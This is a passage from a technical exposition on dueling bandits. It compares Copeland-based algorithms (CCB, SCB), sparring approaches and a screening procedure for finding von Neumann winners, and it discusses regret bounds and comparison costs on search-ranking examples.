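where C is the number of Copeland winners. Δ is the smallest distance from 50% among the win probabilities that matter to the proof, which leaves out many near-ties. Using the smallest distance in the whole table would make the bound tens of thousands of times larger, on average, in the search-ranking data.

The K² term doesn't grow with T, but it can still be larger than the K ln T term. With 200 options, about the number of experiments that Bing ran at once, K ln T exceeds K² only after e²⁰⁰ (about 10⁸⁷) rounds, far more than any system could run.

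Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB) removes this term by sampling. To get one reading of an option's score, it picks a random opponent, compares the two until the winner is clear, and records 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. The average of these readings approaches the normalised Copeland score. SCB takes readings for all remaining options and drops any option whose range falls entirely below another's. The 2d + 1 lemma limits how many options can have nearly the best score, so most drop out early. SCB starts afresh in phases of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 rounds and so on, and if it finds a winner before a phase ends, it compares that winner with itself until the end. Its expected regret is of the order of

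K (L + log K) log T / Δ²,

but Δ is now the smallest distance from 50% anywhere in the table, because SCB may spend many comparisons deciding which of two poor options is better.

In tests, CCB had the lowest regret on the five-ranker table shown earlier, and SCB did much better than CCB on an artificial table of 500 options, where three options form a cycle and beat the other 497. In both tables, the Copeland winners are also the von Neumann winner's support, so a learner that found all the Copeland winners would also have found the support.

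Minimising Copeland regret doesn't require finding every Copeland winner. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, derived the lowest regret that any consistently good algorithm can achieve in the long run. To be confident in a Copeland winner, a learner has to rule out every set of mistaken results that would put another option ahead. It needs to do this for only one Copeland winner, so the bound doesn't depend on C, the number of Copeland winners. The best algorithm for Copeland regret may therefore learn less about the von Neumann winner's support than CCB does.

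They also gave an algorithm that achieves this optimum and another that runs quickly and comes close. Averaged over 10,000 random subsets of 16 rankers, the coefficient of ln T is about 670 at the optimum, 730 for the quick algorithm and 880,000 in CCB's guarantee. In one test on rankers, the quick algorithm's measured regret was less than a third of the other algorithms'. Copeland methods therefore still had a lot of room to get faster after 2015.

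### Two learners playing each other

Another way to learn a von Neumann winner is sparring, in which two copies of a learning algorithm play the game that defines it. Each copy picks an option, and the copy whose option wins gets +1 while the other gets −1. Each adapts to the other's choices. In the long run, neither copy could have done much better by always picking the same option, so the average of the distributions that one copy used is close to a von Neumann winner.

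Dudík and colleagues prove a bound for this method. With probability at least 1 − δ, no option beats the average distribution by more than ε after a number of rounds of the order of

K ln(K/δ) / ε².

Sparring needs about 1/K as many comparisons as estimating the whole matrix to the same accuracy from random pairs, and it does not use Copeland scores.

A small support can make learning faster still. In *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits*, Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues (2016) introduced an algorithm called Sparse Sparring. If the von Neumann winner is unique and has s options in its support, the algorithm's regret is of order √(sT), up to logarithmic factors, plus a constant that depends on the table. The best earlier bound was √(KT). With 136 options and a support of three, this cuts the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret by a factor of about 45,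 once T is large enough for the constant not to matter.

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, obtained a related bound with a simpler method that doesn't need a unique solution. Both players run an existing algorithm, Tsallis-INF. In each round, each player gives higher probabilities to options with lower estimated losses so far, while keeping some probability on the others. A player sees a result only for the option it picked, so it estimates that option's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of picking it. This makes the estimates correct on average, even for options it rarely picks.

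For a comparison matrix, their bound on each player's regret is at most of the order of

√((s − 1)T) + ln T × Σ_b 1/r(b).

Here s is the size of the largest support, the sum covers the options outside it, and r(b) is the margin by which b loses to the draw. If there is a Condorcet winner, then s = 1, so the first term disappears and the regret grows only with ln T. Ito and colleagues interpret the ln T term roughly as the regret from finding out which options don't belong in the support.

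An option's contribution to the sum depends on how it does against the von Neumann winner, which can be very different from its Copeland score. In the 99-option tournament, if the stronger option always wins, every option outside the cycle loses to the draw by 1/3 and so adds 3 to the sum. This includes the top option outside the cycle, which has 96 wins. In the five-option table of Dudík and colleagues, d and e add 30 and 60 because they lose to the draw by only about 0.033 and 0.017.

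### A screening procedure

Neither of these results uses Copeland scores. A simple way to bring the scores in would be to screen the options before solving the game:

1. List the options with low Copeland losses.
2. Find the von Neumann winner of the smaller table that contains only the listed options.
3. Test this draw against every other option.
4. If any option beats the draw, add it to the list and solve the game again. Otherwise, stop.

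With exact margins, the final answer is correct whatever list one starts from, though a bad list means more work. The draw doesn't lose to any listed option because it solves the game restricted to those options, and the last test shows that it doesn't lose to any other option either. The procedure must end because each repetition adds at least one option to the list.

Checking an answer with s supported options requires the results among those options and their results against all the others, which comes to

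s(s − 1)/2 + s(K − s)

pairs. For 136 options and a support of three, this is 3 + 3 × 133 = 402 of the 9,180 pairs, or 4.4%. For a support of five, the largest in the search-ranking data, it is 665 pairs. In the artificial 500-option table it is 1,494 of 124,750, or 1.2%.

The list of options with at most five losses may be longer than the support, but the 2d + 1 lemma limits it to 11 options. Solving their game requires comparing up to 55 pairs, and testing three supported options against the 125 unlisted ones takes another 375. If no option beats the draw, the total is 430 pairs.

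This count leaves out the looks needed to find the options with low losses. Calculating every Copeland score exactly takes the whole table, and screening then saves only some computing time. When one look settles a pair and the Copeland winners have few losses, the method behind SCB finds one of these winners in on the order of K ln K ln(K/δ) looks. For 136 options and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 6,400 before any constant factor, so the method may save nothing over looking at all 9,180 pairs. For 10,000 options it is about 1.3 million, compared with 50 million pairs. Screening is therefore more promising for very large tables.

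Dudík and colleagues considered even larger searches, such as choosing among all possible decision trees that pick a ranking based on information about a user. They avoid testing each policy separately by using a standard classification algorithm to find the one that does best against the current draw. This algorithm could replace the one-by-one tests in the screening procedure, but it wouldn't supply the Copeland scores for the starting list.

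### Starting with the options that beat a Copeland winner

A learner that has confirmed a Copeland winner a knows which options beat it. Those options and a make a short starting list, which the learner can build without knowing any other option's score. In the sign version, as shown earlier, the list holds at least half the von Neumann mass. If the support has three options, each has a third of the mass, so the list must contain at least two of them.

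The margin version gives a weaker guarantee. The list always contains at least one supported option, because a draw from only options that a beats would lose to a. If a is in the support and isn't a Condorcet winner, the list contains at least two supported options, since a can tie with the draw only if some supported option beats it. In most of the search-ranking tables, every Copeland winner was in the support, so it wouldn't have mattered which one the learner found.

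The 99-option tournament shows how much the starting list matters. A list chosen by score alone must include every option with at least 65 wins, 35 in all, to contain the three options in the support. The highest-scoring option outside the support loses to only two options, both in the support, so the list based on its defeats starts with just three options.

The remaining supported option is harder to find. Suppose the top outsider loses to y and z, and y beats z. Then y beats the other two listed options, so the next draw is y alone. In the full table, 33 options beat y. One of them, x, completes the cycle, and adding it ends the search. But adding all 33 brings the list to 36 options, which is no improvement on listing by score.

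In the five-option table, this approach ends up using every option. The list starts with d, the Copeland winner, and a, the only option that beats d. The first draw is a alone. Options c and e beat a, so they join the list, and the new draw gives a, c and d probabilities of 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12. Option b beats this draw by about 0.04. Adding b gives the correct answer, an even draw from a, b and c, in which d has no probability. Listing the four options with the lowest losses would have given the right draw at the first attempt, but it would have left out only e.

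### The cost of noisy comparisons

When comparisons are noisy, the number needed to decide who wins a pair is proportional to one over the square of the margin, and Copeland scores can depend on very narrow wins. In the five-ranker table, r3 is a Copeland winner only because it beats r4 by 50.4% to 49.6%, a margin of 0.008, which takes about 62,500 comparisons to equal two standard errors. The von Neumann winner beats r4 by about 0.044, which takes about 2,100 comparisons to establish equally well. A screening method that requires exact Copeland scores could therefore use most of its comparisons on a result that the final check doesn't need.

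The check can take less work than testing all 402 pairs. One can compare each outside option repeatedly with fresh draws from the proposed winner, which estimates its average result directly, instead of testing it against each supported option separately. For 136 options and a support of three, this takes 133 tests instead of 399.

Even so, testing every option to within ε takes on the order of K ln(K/δ)/ε² comparisons, the same as sparring takes to find an approximate von Neumann winner from scratch. If many options nearly tie with the draw, a procedure that includes this check can't improve on sparring by more than a constant factor, whatever list it starts from. Screening saves more comparisons when most options lose clearly. Ignoring the logarithm, rejecting an option that loses by 1/3 takes on the order of 9 comparisons, while testing one to within 0.05 takes on the order of 400.

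*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* describes a method for tables with a Condorcet winner that also separates finding an answer from checking it. The learner first finds a likely winner with moderate confidence and, for each other option, notes the option that seems to beat it by the most. It then uses the extra comparisons needed for high confidence only to check those K − 1 defeats, which is easier than finding the winner. Screening could work the same way, with rough estimates of Copeland scores for the starting list and more careful ones for the final test.
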